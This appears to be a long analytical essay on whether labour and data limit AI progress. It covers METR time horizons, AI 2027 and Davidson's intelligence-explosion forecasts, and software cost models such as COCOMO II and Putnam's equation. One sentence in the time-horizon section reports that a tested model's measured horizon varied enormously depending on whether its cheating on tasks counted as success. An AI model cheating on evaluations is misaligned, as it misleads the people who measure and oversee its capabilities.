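In 2025, GPT-4.1 could accept a million tokens, but its accuracy on simple recall tasks fell to 60 percent at 128,000. Part of the reason is that models of this kind give each token in the input a weight, and the weights always add up to 1. With N tokens, the average weight is 1/N, so a crucial detail competes with more tokens in a longer input. Engineers can add a search tool or have the model summarize older material, but the model still has to learn what to look up and what to keep.

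The argument depends most on step 3. Its proponent compared the problem to training a model on three-word phrases and expecting it to write a coherent page. If models could learn to do long projects by training on shorter ones, or on their own attempts, companies would not need the records.

The estimated delay ranged from a few years to several decades. A simulation accompanied the estimate, but its inputs were rough guesses about how many records a model would need, how good they had to be, and whether companies could use their existing archives. AI 2027 had assumed that AI companies would pay 20,000 people to record themselves doing long tasks. If each task took six months, that would produce 40,000 records a year, which might be plenty or far too few. Hiring more people would produce more records, but each would still take six months.

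So far, progress has not slowed as tasks have become longer than the available examples, though step 3 implies it should have. The table combines figures from emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and Faisal.

| Model | METR's measurement | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 50 minutes |
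| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

This is nearly a 50-fold increase in 20 months. The later figures are uncertain. Before the November update, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

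The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although one kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that raising the horizon from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than raising it from three minutes to 30. The best models made most of that harder advance in 2025.

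Reinforcement learning (RL) is probably one reason the predicted slowdown did not appear. The model learns from its own attempts, so nobody has to record an expert doing the task, which weakens step 3. The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not shown up by November.

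A weaker version of the data argument is still plausible. Somebody has to build long tasks and work out how to check them, and this probably gets harder as the tasks get longer. In the exchange about Amdahl's law, Lifland made the related point that a program that takes months to write may have a clear final test but often has vague intermediate steps, and a model that gets feedback only at the end has little to learn from. METR's shortage of long tasks suggests that they are hard to make even for a group that specializes in them. A working week is still far short of six months, so nobody has yet tested the argument on tasks of the length it was about.

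### Whether the shortage will last

None of these arguments proves that labor limits progress today. To test that directly, a company would need to add a lot of skilled labor without adding chips, then see whether progress sped up. Something like this has happened at Anthropic because of AI tools, although its compute did not stay fixed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This was much more than some close observers had expected. Greenblatt, who had argued against the Amdahl's-law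 critique, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

If METR is right that extra labor from AI sped up Anthropic's progress, then a shortage of labor had been slowing it. But the same finding is evidence against a lasting shortage, because AI is now supplying some of the missing labor. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders cannot properly check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

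Anyone who predicts a lasting shortage also has to explain why so many cautious forecasts have been wrong. One of AI 2027's authors told the critic that their median date for artificial general intelligence had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, partly because AI kept doing better than expected. The critic agreed that this was a reason for doubt, but thought recent progress had also shown how much work was left, so the goal was farther away than people had realized.

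## The view that AI will remove the labor limit

Some forecasters agree that labor and data now hold AI companies back, but expect AI to take over the work within a few years. They disagree about when that will happen and how much progress will speed up while people still do part of the work.

### The superhuman coder

AI 2027's first major milestone is the superhuman coder. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define it as the point when a company could use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with the average agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, use the same numbers but count all of the company's human researchers. By that count, a company with 500 researchers would have 15,000 agents and 95 percent of its compute left for experiments,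 training and customers. The agents must be able to write code in any researcher's specialty, but they don't have to decide which experiments to run.

Lifland and Jurkovic did consider how much harder real projects are than tests. They started from an AI that does very well on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each remaining gap. These are some of the median estimates:

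| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Two professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| To work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 months | 11 months |
| To work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 months | 18 months |
| To handle several projects that have to fit together | 1.4 months | 2 months |
| To become cheap and fast enough | 7 months | 13.5 months |

Someone who has run a large software project might find even the longer estimates optimistic. Lifland and Jurkovic had some data on costs, but they say their estimates for the other three gaps are much less rigorous. The forecasters' numbers for the first two gaps are about three times Lifland's, which suggests that the estimates depend a good deal on judgment.

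### Why coding comes before research judgment

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Implementation means writing the code, running it and watching for problems. Selection means choosing what to try and interpreting the results, a skill researchers call research taste.

People who hold this view expect AI to master implementation first because that skill is easier to train. People have written huge amounts of code, and a computer can often check new code by running tests, so companies can generate more training tasks automatically. It is much harder to check whether a research idea was good.

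For a while, then, scientists with good judgment would direct large teams of AI coders. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding would become about 100 times faster, but guessed that algorithms would improve only five times as fast as before, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. They reached the second figure by multiplying several smaller guesses. For example, a company could give most of its chips to its best project, because that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code. They thought this would make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. Running smaller experiments might multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, and catching bugs and stopping failed runs early might do the same.

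This way of estimating the speedup is shaky. When they used the same method for the next milestone, an AI that can do the whole job of the best researcher, it gave a speedup of 417. They thought that was too high and used 25 instead, based mainly on small surveys of researchers.

Lifland has since revised parts of the model. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the newer version gives a roughly 15-fold speedup even with unlimited coding labor, because experiments and research taste then become the limits. Lifland also said the original timelines model wrongly assumed that if AI doubled researchers' output, software would improve twice as fast. This ignored that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

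### From coder to researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would also be a superhuman researcher. They estimated that if it were not, human researchers working without AI would need about four years to close the gap. Their median estimate with AI speeding up the work was about four months.

Data work could take up much of that time. They gave a 25 percent chance to a scenario in which the AI lacks only the right training environments. In these, it might have to replicate a paper or predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Human engineers would need one to four years to build and test the environments, and AI coders could do it much faster. But somebody still has to know the right answers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this could be a serious obstacle because many research questions have no answer key. METR found that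 models designed no useful AI evaluations, which suggests that the obstacle remains.

Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier since 2025. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using it. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, partly because the AI Futures Project now expected less help from AI along the way. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

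By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also includes a simple extrapolation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, and that the gain (the speedup minus 1) was doubling every five months. If the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

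The biggest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Forecasts that move by years within 12 months depend heavily on the latest evidence, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence in its report could be interpreted in more than one way.

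### Years of partial automation

Greenblatt argued in 2025 that AI would transform research engineering well before it could replace researchers. The argument concerned AI that could do self-contained, eight-hour engineering tasks inside an AI company about half the time. Greenblatt guessed that this would be about as useful as making the engineers twice as fast, and estimated the effect on research with a simple formula:

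speedup of AI research = (speedup of engineering)^(0.7 × 0.6)

The 0.7 accounts for engineering being only part of research labor, and the 0.6 for labor being only one input alongside compute. If engineers work twice as fast, research goes about 1.3 times as fast. AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which engineers' speed does not affect in this calculation, so overall progress goes about 1.2 times as fast. If engineers work four times as fast, overall progress goes 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt considered these numbers generous and put the likely speedup from eight-hour AI at 1.15 times.

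Small speedups still add up. Greenblatt assumed that a superhuman coder was five years away at the current pace. When he accounted for increasing help from AI, the wait fell to about 3.5 years. But most of the acceleration came near the end, and overall progress took about three years to double in speed.

Greenblatt therefore expected a period of about 1.5 to 4 years in which AI would greatly speed up engineering but people would still be necessary. Greenblatt predicted that during this period some people would say the intelligence explosion had already happened and was harmless, while others would keep warning that full automation was only months away.

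AI has since improved faster than Greenblatt expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, time horizons were only a third to a half as long as on METR's. AI's performance on easily checked tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much of a company's work it can do.

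Progress at Anthropic has also sped up more than Greenblatt expected, but his basic distinction still seems right. Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast for overall progress to double. If partial automation lasts for years, a compute-based forecast would fall behind gradually, with the largest errors toward the end.

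### Data during an intelligence explosion

Automating engineers does not by itself provide better training data. Davidson, who works at the research organization Forethought, addressed this problem in its article *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*. The article concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster with little growth in hardware. It starts from the point when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.

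Davidson divides data problems into three kinds:

- **Quantity:** the company needs more data like the data it has, such as more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** it needs better examples of skills that its data already covers, such as expert solutions in place of average ones.
- **Coverage:** it needs examples of skills missing from its data, such as the steps an analyst takes to build a financial model when the company has only finished models.

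Davidson doubts that the quantity of data will be much of a problem, because software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. The other two kinds of problem are more serious.

The quality problem comes from what Davidson calls the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data a company can get from human experts and what they have made. Companies have been getting closer to it. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Other firms turn complicated human-built software into RL environments. Once AI is better than the experts, neither method is enough, and AI has to create better examples than any person could, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time.

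Reinforcement learning already produces some data above the ceiling, because people can set and check problems that they can't solve. So Davidson expects data quality to keep improving, but more slowly. But data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time, and if software progress in those fields has not slowed, the ceiling may not matter much.

Davidson calls the coverage problem the "paradigm tax". Current models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A person could learn the new design from a few papers, but language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on the ones it invents.

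A company could have AI write the large and varied set of examples needed for each new technique, although AI-written data often works less well than human-written data. It could also develop AI that learns from fewer examples, and once that worked well enough, the company would no longer need such a large set for each technique.

One reader of the Forethought article thought an accelerating explosion might be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people, because good research taste in a fast-changing field depends on learning from a few recent examples. Davidson expects AI to reach that efficiency quickly once it is doing the research. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, explains this optimism by noting that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more practice.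 The teenager's example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long it would take to build a machine that can do it. Davidson also says it is unclear how much language models' learning efficiency has improved.

### Does a constant handicap leave acceleration intact?

Davidson mainly argues that these problems would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose that without them, AI would take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make both steps 50 percent longer, the steps take six months and 1.5 months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first. Forethought argues that the slowdown should be about equal at each step, because no step above the ceiling can draw on better human data and every new technique comes without human explanations.

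The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the handicap being a constant multiple. Call the ratio of one step's length to the previous step's q, so that progress accelerates when q is below 1. If data problems multiply the first step by h₁ and the second by h₂, the new ratio is

q × h₂/h₁

When h₁ and h₂ are equal, they cancel. When the handicap grows, progress keeps accelerating only if h₂/h₁ is less than 1/q. In Davidson's example q is ¼, so the handicap would have to grow more than fourfold from one step to the next to stop the acceleration. If the underlying acceleration is weaker, a much smaller increase is enough. In the table, each step would take 80 percent as long as the one before if there were no data problems:

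| Step | No handicap | Constant handicap of 1.5 | Handicap that grows by half at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 6.4 months | 9.6 months | 21.6 months |

In the last column, progress slows down even though AI is getting better at research.

RL tasks could produce a handicap like this. Suppose each new generation of AI needs longer and harder tasks to learn from. The company has to test each task by running many attempts at it, and longer attempts use more computing time. In a software intelligence explosion, there are few new chips. If the computing time needed to check tasks rises faster than AI gets more efficient at checking them, data work takes up a growing share of the chips and each generation takes longer than the last.

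A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter similarly argues that AI companies have kept finding new kinds of training data when progress seemed likely to slow, but that many of these sources are approaching diminishing returns. The reader expects companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom RL environments by the time AI can automate AI research, and cites this as a main reason to doubt an explosion driven by software alone.

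The paradigm tax might grow too, at least for a while. The first techniques AI invents will probably resemble existing ones, so a lot of what people have written will still be useful. Later techniques may have less in common with anything people have written about. The tax would stop growing once human writing was no help at all.

It also matters whether the handicap is a multiple or a fixed amount of time. If preparing data for a new technique always took two months, Davidson's steps of four months and one month would become six months and three months. Progress would still accelerate, but no step could take less than two months.

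Davidson says the handicap could shrink if data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Past progress would then already include that slowdown. Above the ceiling the difficulty would stop increasing, so progress would accelerate more than past trends suggest. Davidson thinks a single jump in difficulty at the ceiling is more likely. Nobody has measured which is right, so the constant handicap is an assumption, though a plausible one. It is safest if the explosion would otherwise accelerate strongly.

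Davidson takes more seriously a related problem, which is that some algorithms, including the Transformer, pay off only in large training runs. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also discusses this problem. If companies can't keep increasing the size of their runs, algorithms might improve only half as fast. That would halve r, the parameter that determines whether software progress accelerates on its own, and Davidson says it could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Davidson counts this as a shortage of compute rather than data.

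### Before and after the explosion

Davidson would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. After the explosion, AI would still have to learn most of the jobs in the economy, but Davidson thinks the data could be collected quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such records with a firm that also sells AI to their competitors, but Davidson expects most would eventually make exclusive deals. He also expects that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

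Davidson is much less confident about the period before the explosion. The Forethought article says that data could significantly delay the first automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to train on but far less data that shows good research taste, and skills that models learn through RL still seem to transfer only to fairly similar tasks. If transfer doesn't improve, companies may have to record their researchers' screens and build RL environments for most parts of AI research. People would have to do much of that work, because AI that could do it would not exist yet.

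## How software effort grows with the size of a project and its staff

Until AI can do the engineering and data work, a company that wants to work faster has to hire more people. How much time they save depends on the parallelization penalty, λ. The pace of work grows in proportion to staff size raised to the power λ, which Davidson set at 0.7. Researchers who study software costs have collected evidence on this question since the 1970s, mostly from business, military and open-source projects.

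### Brooks's law

The computer scientist Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, published *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975. It contains the rule now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

One of the book's examples shows how this can happen. Three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months of work remain. Finishing in the two months left would take 4.5 people, so the manager hires two more. The newcomers need a month of training, and one of the original three has to train them, so only two people make progress that month. Seven person-months of work then remain, and five people have one month to do it.

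Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* reprints a passage in which Brooks considers a manager who decides early on that the whole estimate was too low and adds six people at once to a team of three. Brooks expected the larger team to deliver a worse product, and to deliver it later, than the original three would have on a new schedule.

Training is a one-time cost, but communication takes time for as long as the project lasts. If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of links is

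n(n − 1)/2

Four people have six links between them, 60 people have 1,770, and 115 people have 6,555. Suppose each link takes half a percent of each person's working time, or about 45 minutes a month. People on a team of 60 then spend 29.5 percent of their time coordinating, and the team does as much work as 42 people who spend no time on it. A team of 100 does the work of about 50 people who don't coordinate, and a team of 120 does slightly less than that. From 60 to 100 people, λ averages about 0.35. Beyond 100 it is negative, because each new person takes up more of the others' working time than they add.

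Companies avoid most of these links by dividing up the work. Ten teams of six, whose leaders coordinate with one another, have 195 links instead of 1,770. This works only if the teams can build their parts largely independently, and Brooks meant the formula for jobs in which every part has to be coordinated with every other. According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". The law is about projects that are already late, when newcomers have little time to make up for the time spent training them, so a company that hires two years ahead mostly avoids that problem.

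### A worked example with COCOMO II

To put numbers on a whole project, engineers use cost models. Barry Boehm published one of the best known, the Constructive Cost Model or COCOMO, in 1981. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives a later version, with constants fitted to 161 projects. Its formula for effort, in person-months, is

effort = 2.94 × size^E × M, where E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors)

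Size is in thousands of new lines of code. M is the product of multipliers for factors such as staff experience and how reliable the software has to be. At nominal settings, M is 1.

The five scale factors reflect how unfamiliar the product is, how rigid the requirements are, how much risk remains in the design, how badly the people involved work together and how immature the development process is. Their nominal values add up to 18.97, so E is about 1.10. Because E is above 1, effort grows faster than size (a diseconomy of scale). According to the USC Center for Software Engineering, this is mainly because larger projects have more people who need to communicate and parts that take more work to fit together.

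A second formula turns effort into calendar time:

months = 3.67 × effort^F, where F = 0.28 + 0.2 × (E − 0.91)

Consider a company that wants to build a new system for training and serving AI models, with 500,000 lines of new code. At nominal settings, F is 0.318, and the formulas give

effort = 2.94 × 500^1.0997 ≈ 2,730 person-months

months = 3.67 × 2,730^0.318 ≈ 45

The average staff is 2,730 divided by 45.4, or 60 people.

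These numbers depend heavily on the settings. The estimate for the same system is about 840 person-months with the best rating on all five scale factors and about 6,000 with the worst. The manual's example of an "average, large project" uses an exponent of 1.15, which would give about 3,730. The comparisons between versions of the project are more useful than any single estimate.

| Project | Effort (person-months) | Time (months) | Average staff |
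|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 lines, nominal schedule | 2,730 | 45.4 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 lines, nominal schedule | 5,850 | 57.9 | 101 |
| 500,000 lines, 85 percent of nominal time | 3,110 | 38.6 | 81 |
| 500,000 lines, 75 percent of nominal time | 3,910 | 34.1 | 115 |

Doubling the size of the system multiplies effort by 2.14, so each line takes only about 7 percent more effort. Even with 41 more people, the company needs another year. To finish the larger system in the original 45 months, it would have to compress the new schedule to about 78 percent of nominal. Interpolating between the manual's multipliers gives an effort of about 7,800 person-months, or 171 people, nearly three times the original staff.

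The last two rows show how much time extra staff can save when the system stays the same. Going from 60 people to 81 saves almost seven months, and going from 81 to 115 saves another four and a half. λ is about 0.55 for the first increase and about 0.36 for the second. For the two together, it is about 0.45, well below Davidson's 0.7.

Rushing the project adds more than 40 percent to the original effort, because people have to do more work early on to settle the design and remove risks, and more testing and documentation in parallel later. The scale stops at 75 percent of the nominal schedule, with no multiplier for anything faster. In this model, then, a company can shorten a 45-month project by at most 11 months, however much it spends. Stretching the schedule to 160 percent of the nominal time doesn't save money either, because the project needs a smaller team but needs administration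 for longer, and total effort stays the same.

### Putnam's steeper trade-off

Lawrence Putnam, who developed a rival model in the 1970s, thought that rushing was much more expensive. Putnam, in *Software Costing and Life Cycle Control*, relates the size of a system to effort and time with what Putnam called the software equation:

S = C × K^(1/3) × t^(4/3)

S is the number of lines of source code and t is the development time in years. K is all the effort over the system's life, in person-years, including maintenance. C is a "technology constant" that is higher when programmers have better tools. In Putnam's model, staffing rises to a peak around delivery and then tails off, and about 40 percent of the effort comes before the peak. Solving for development effort gives

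development effort = 0.4 × S³ / (C³ × t⁴)

The important part is t⁴. If nothing else changes, cutting the schedule by a tenth raises effort by about half.

Putnam, in *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate*, estimated the effort needed to build a planned system of 98,475 lines on different schedules. Building it in two years would take 23.6 person-years. The shortest possible schedule, 1.81 years, would take 35.4 person-years, and a more relaxed 2.21 years would take only 15.9. Dividing effort by time gives an average staff of about 20 people for the shortest schedule and about seven for the relaxed one, which would finish less than five months later.

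Average staff is effort divided by time, so it varies as 1/t⁵. Pace therefore varies as the fifth root of staff, so λ is 0.2. Doubling the staff shortens the schedule by only 13 percent. Cutting the schedule by 25 percent would require 4.2 times as many people, compared with 1.9 times in COCOMO II.

Putnam also set a minimum schedule, based on a limit on how quickly a project can absorb staff. At that limit, effort grows as size to the power 9/7 in his equations, so a system twice as large takes 2.4 times the effort. With the technology constant and staffing limit from Putnam's example, a system of 500,000 lines would take at least 43.5 months, and finishing in that time would take about 3,430 person-months. This minimum is close to COCOMO II's nominal schedule, but COCOMO II allows a schedule as short as 34 months.

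The fourth power may not be exact. Putnam described the equation as partly theory and partly a fit to data. To fit more than 400 systems, Putnam had to use two series of six or seven values for the technology constant C, ranging from about 600 to 14,000. When C can vary this much, the equation can follow the general trend well even if the exponent on time is wrong.

The minimum schedule is also uncertain. QSM's *impossible region revisited*, from the company behind Putnam's model, fitted newer projects and found that the usual duration was about 2.0 times the cube root of effort. For 2,730 person-months, that gives 28 months with an average of 98 people. Projects and definitions differ between the two datasets, but QSM's usual schedule is six months shorter than the shortest one in COCOMO II. Extra people save less and less time in both models, but the models differ on how quickly the savings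 shrink and where they stop.

### Whether larger projects cost more per line

Most published studies of project data seem to show that larger projects take less work per line, whereas COCOMO II assumes they take more. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models* (2012), cite a survey of 12 studies whose exponents on size ranged from 0.66 to 1.49. Eight of the 12 were below 1, meaning that larger projects took less work per line. A tenfold increase in size would multiply effort by 4.6 at the lowest exponent and by 31 at the highest.

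The effect may change with size, which would reconcile these results. A small project can gain by growing, because it spreads fixed work such as setting up tools over more code, while a very large one loses more to coordination. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, used this idea to look for the most productive project size in nine datasets and found that it varied a great deal.

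*Evidence on economies of scale in software development* (Banker, Chang and Kemerer, 1994) examined 11 datasets and found both economies and diseconomies of scale. Besides standard statistical tests, it used data envelopment analysis, which compares each project with the most efficient ones instead of fitting a curve through the average. *A Field Study of Scale Economies in Software Maintenance* (1997) also used data envelopment analysis and found clear economies of scale in software maintenance at a large financial company.

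In *The question of scale economies in software*, Barbara Kitchenham (2002) pointed out that researchers had reached different conclusions from much the same data, and traced many of the conflicts to their methods. She thought the assumptions behind data envelopment analysis made it unsuitable for most software datasets.

The later paper with Jørgensen identifies a more basic problem with how researchers estimate the exponent. They usually fit a line that predicts the logarithm of effort from the logarithm of size, but nobody measures size exactly. Some projects look large only because their code was overcounted, and these took less effort than their apparent size suggests. Others look small because of an undercount. Both errors flatten the line, so large projects appear to take less effort than they do. If a researcher instead predicts size from effort, errors in the effort records bias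 the estimated exponent in the opposite direction.

Jørgensen and Kitchenham showed this with simulated data in which effort was proportional to size, so the true exponent was 1. The correlation between the logarithms of effort and size was 0.8, which is common in real data. The usual method gave an exponent of about 0.8, which would indicate a strong economy of scale. The reverse method gave the equivalent of about 1.25, which would indicate a strong diseconomy. When they dropped the quarter of projects with the least effort, because real datasets often lack such projects, the usual method gave 0.55.

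So the exponents below 1 are weak evidence that large projects take less effort per line. They don't show that large projects take more effort per line either, although many engineers believe this from experience. Jørgensen and Kitchenham recommended directly comparing how much time large and small projects spend on communication, administration and testing. They could not find a good study even of whether management takes up a larger share of the work on large projects.

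These exponents describe how effort grows with the size of the product, so they don't estimate λ, which describes the effect of having more people build the same product. With an exponent of 1.1, each time an AI company's system doubles in size, the effort per line rises by only about 7 percent. The amount of new code affects total effort far more than this penalty does, unless the true exponent is near the top of the published range.

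### Whether larger teams get less done per person

Studies that measure team size come closer to λ. Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects*, used records that the European Space Agency had collected from its contractors and other companies. On 64 projects, size alone explained about 40 percent of the variation in effort, with an exponent of 0.73. When they added the peak size of the team, on the 54 projects that reported it, the share rose to about 72 percent and the formula became

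effort ∝ size^0.39 × team^0.99

Taken literally, doubling the team doubles the effort needed for a system of the same size. If average staffing rises in proportion to peak staffing, the project finishes no sooner, and λ is about 0.01.

That is probably too pessimistic. Managers tend to give harder projects larger teams. If they respond to difficulty by adding people rather than time, effort will rise in proportion to team size even when nobody wastes time on communication. Briand and colleagues partly tested this by adding ratings of how demanding the software was, including its reliability requirements and its limits on running time and storage. This lowered the exponent on team size to 0.74, which implies a λ of about 0.26. Only 40 projects had the necessary data, and the ratings surely miss some of the difficulty, so the true λ could be higher.

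Open-source software offers much more data, because anyone can see who changed which line and when. Two groups in Zurich used this data and reached opposite conclusions. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that output typically grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied output by about 2.5. This would be a λ of 1.33, meaning that output grows more than proportionally when more people work in parallel. They suggested that contributors inspire each other to do more work.

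Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, found instead that output per developer fell as teams grew, so λ was below 1. Their title refers to Max Ringelmann, who found in 1913 that people tend to do less each in larger groups. They studied 58 major projects with more than 30,000 developers and over 500,000 commits (recorded changes to the code), and mapped which developers edited the same files. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) recounts that this work pointed to growing coordination overhead as one cause of the decline.

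Sornette's group defended its result in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016). The two groups suspected that they disagreed because they had chosen different projects. Most of Sornette's had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes had deliberately chosen larger ones. A replication of both studies, *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), found that this explained only part of the difference. It mattered more that the groups had measured teams and output in ways that pushed their results in opposite directions.

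The way researchers count people could produce either exponent. If a researcher counts only people who changed the code in a given week, the busy week before a release will have more people and more changes from each of them, even if nobody is helping anyone else. If the researcher counts everyone who contributed in the past year, large projects will include many people who have stopped working on them, and output per person will look low. Popular projects also attract volunteers because they are making progress, so team size may be partly a result of productivity. I would put little weight on either exponent when deciding whether a company should hire another hundred engineers.

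The wider literature is just as mixed. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* mentions a study of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which output grew faster than team size. Another study found that projects did best when a few developers handled most of the work and the rest contributed occasionally. The paid projects and the two cost models suggest a λ between 0.2 and 0.55. Giving the same large job to teams of different sizes would settle the value, but nobody has done this.

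### How far projects overrun their estimates

Project planning is less exact than the formulas above suggest. Putnam complained in the late 1970s that cost overruns of 200 to 300 percent had been common for 25 years. Later surveys found smaller overruns, and *A Review of Software Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60 to 80 percent of projects took more effort or time than planned, with average overruns of about 30 to 40 percent.

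Overruns are spread unevenly across projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent. But one in six went badly wrong, and this group averaged a cost overrun of 200 percent and a schedule overrun of almost 70 percent. These projects account for more than the whole average cost overrun, so the others must have come in roughly 8 percent under budget on average.

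This kind of risk is hard to capture by adding up the uncertainties of a project's parts. For the 98,475-line system, Putnam asked engineers for the smallest, most likely and largest size of each of 11 components. The uncertainty was 31 percent for one component but only 7 percent for the whole system, because some components would turn out larger than expected and others smaller. Putnam then calculated a standard deviation of about three weeks for the whole schedule. The calculation assumes independent errors. If the engineers all misunderstood what the customer wanted, they could underestimate every component. Putnam acknowledged that changed requirements or a late computer could cause much longer delays.

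Forecasters who add up how long each remaining piece of AI engineering should take need to expect an overrun of perhaps a third and allow for a much worse one. Those who extend a past trend need no such adjustment, because the trend already includes the usual delays. Competition also reduces the effect of disastrous overruns on the frontier. If three companies each had an independent one-in-six chance of a disastrous overrun, the chance of all three having one would be less than half a percent. Overruns do not provide a value for λ, but Brooks's law suggests that hiring more people in response to an overrun can make it worse.

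### How much better tools can save

In the 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks argued that no single advance in technology or management would improve software productivity tenfold within a decade. Companies have long hoped that better tools would help more than adding people, which helps little.

Brooks divided software work into two parts. The "essential" part is deciding exactly what the software should do and designing a complicated structure of data and functions that does it. The "accidental" part comes from the tools, such as writing the design in a programming language or waiting for the computer to run it. By Amdahl's law, removing all of the accidental work could raise productivity tenfold only if that work had been at least nine-tenths of the total. Brooks thought its share was already well below that, because high-level programming languages and interactive computing had removed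 much of it.

Brooks's conclusion follows if tools help only with the accidental part of the work. In 1986, AI mostly meant programs that applied rules collected from human experts, and Brooks expected it to help with jobs such as testing. An AI agent that can work out requirements and design a system is doing essential work, and his argument sets no limit on how much effort that could save. If people still have to decide what to build and check that the result matches, that work limits the gain.

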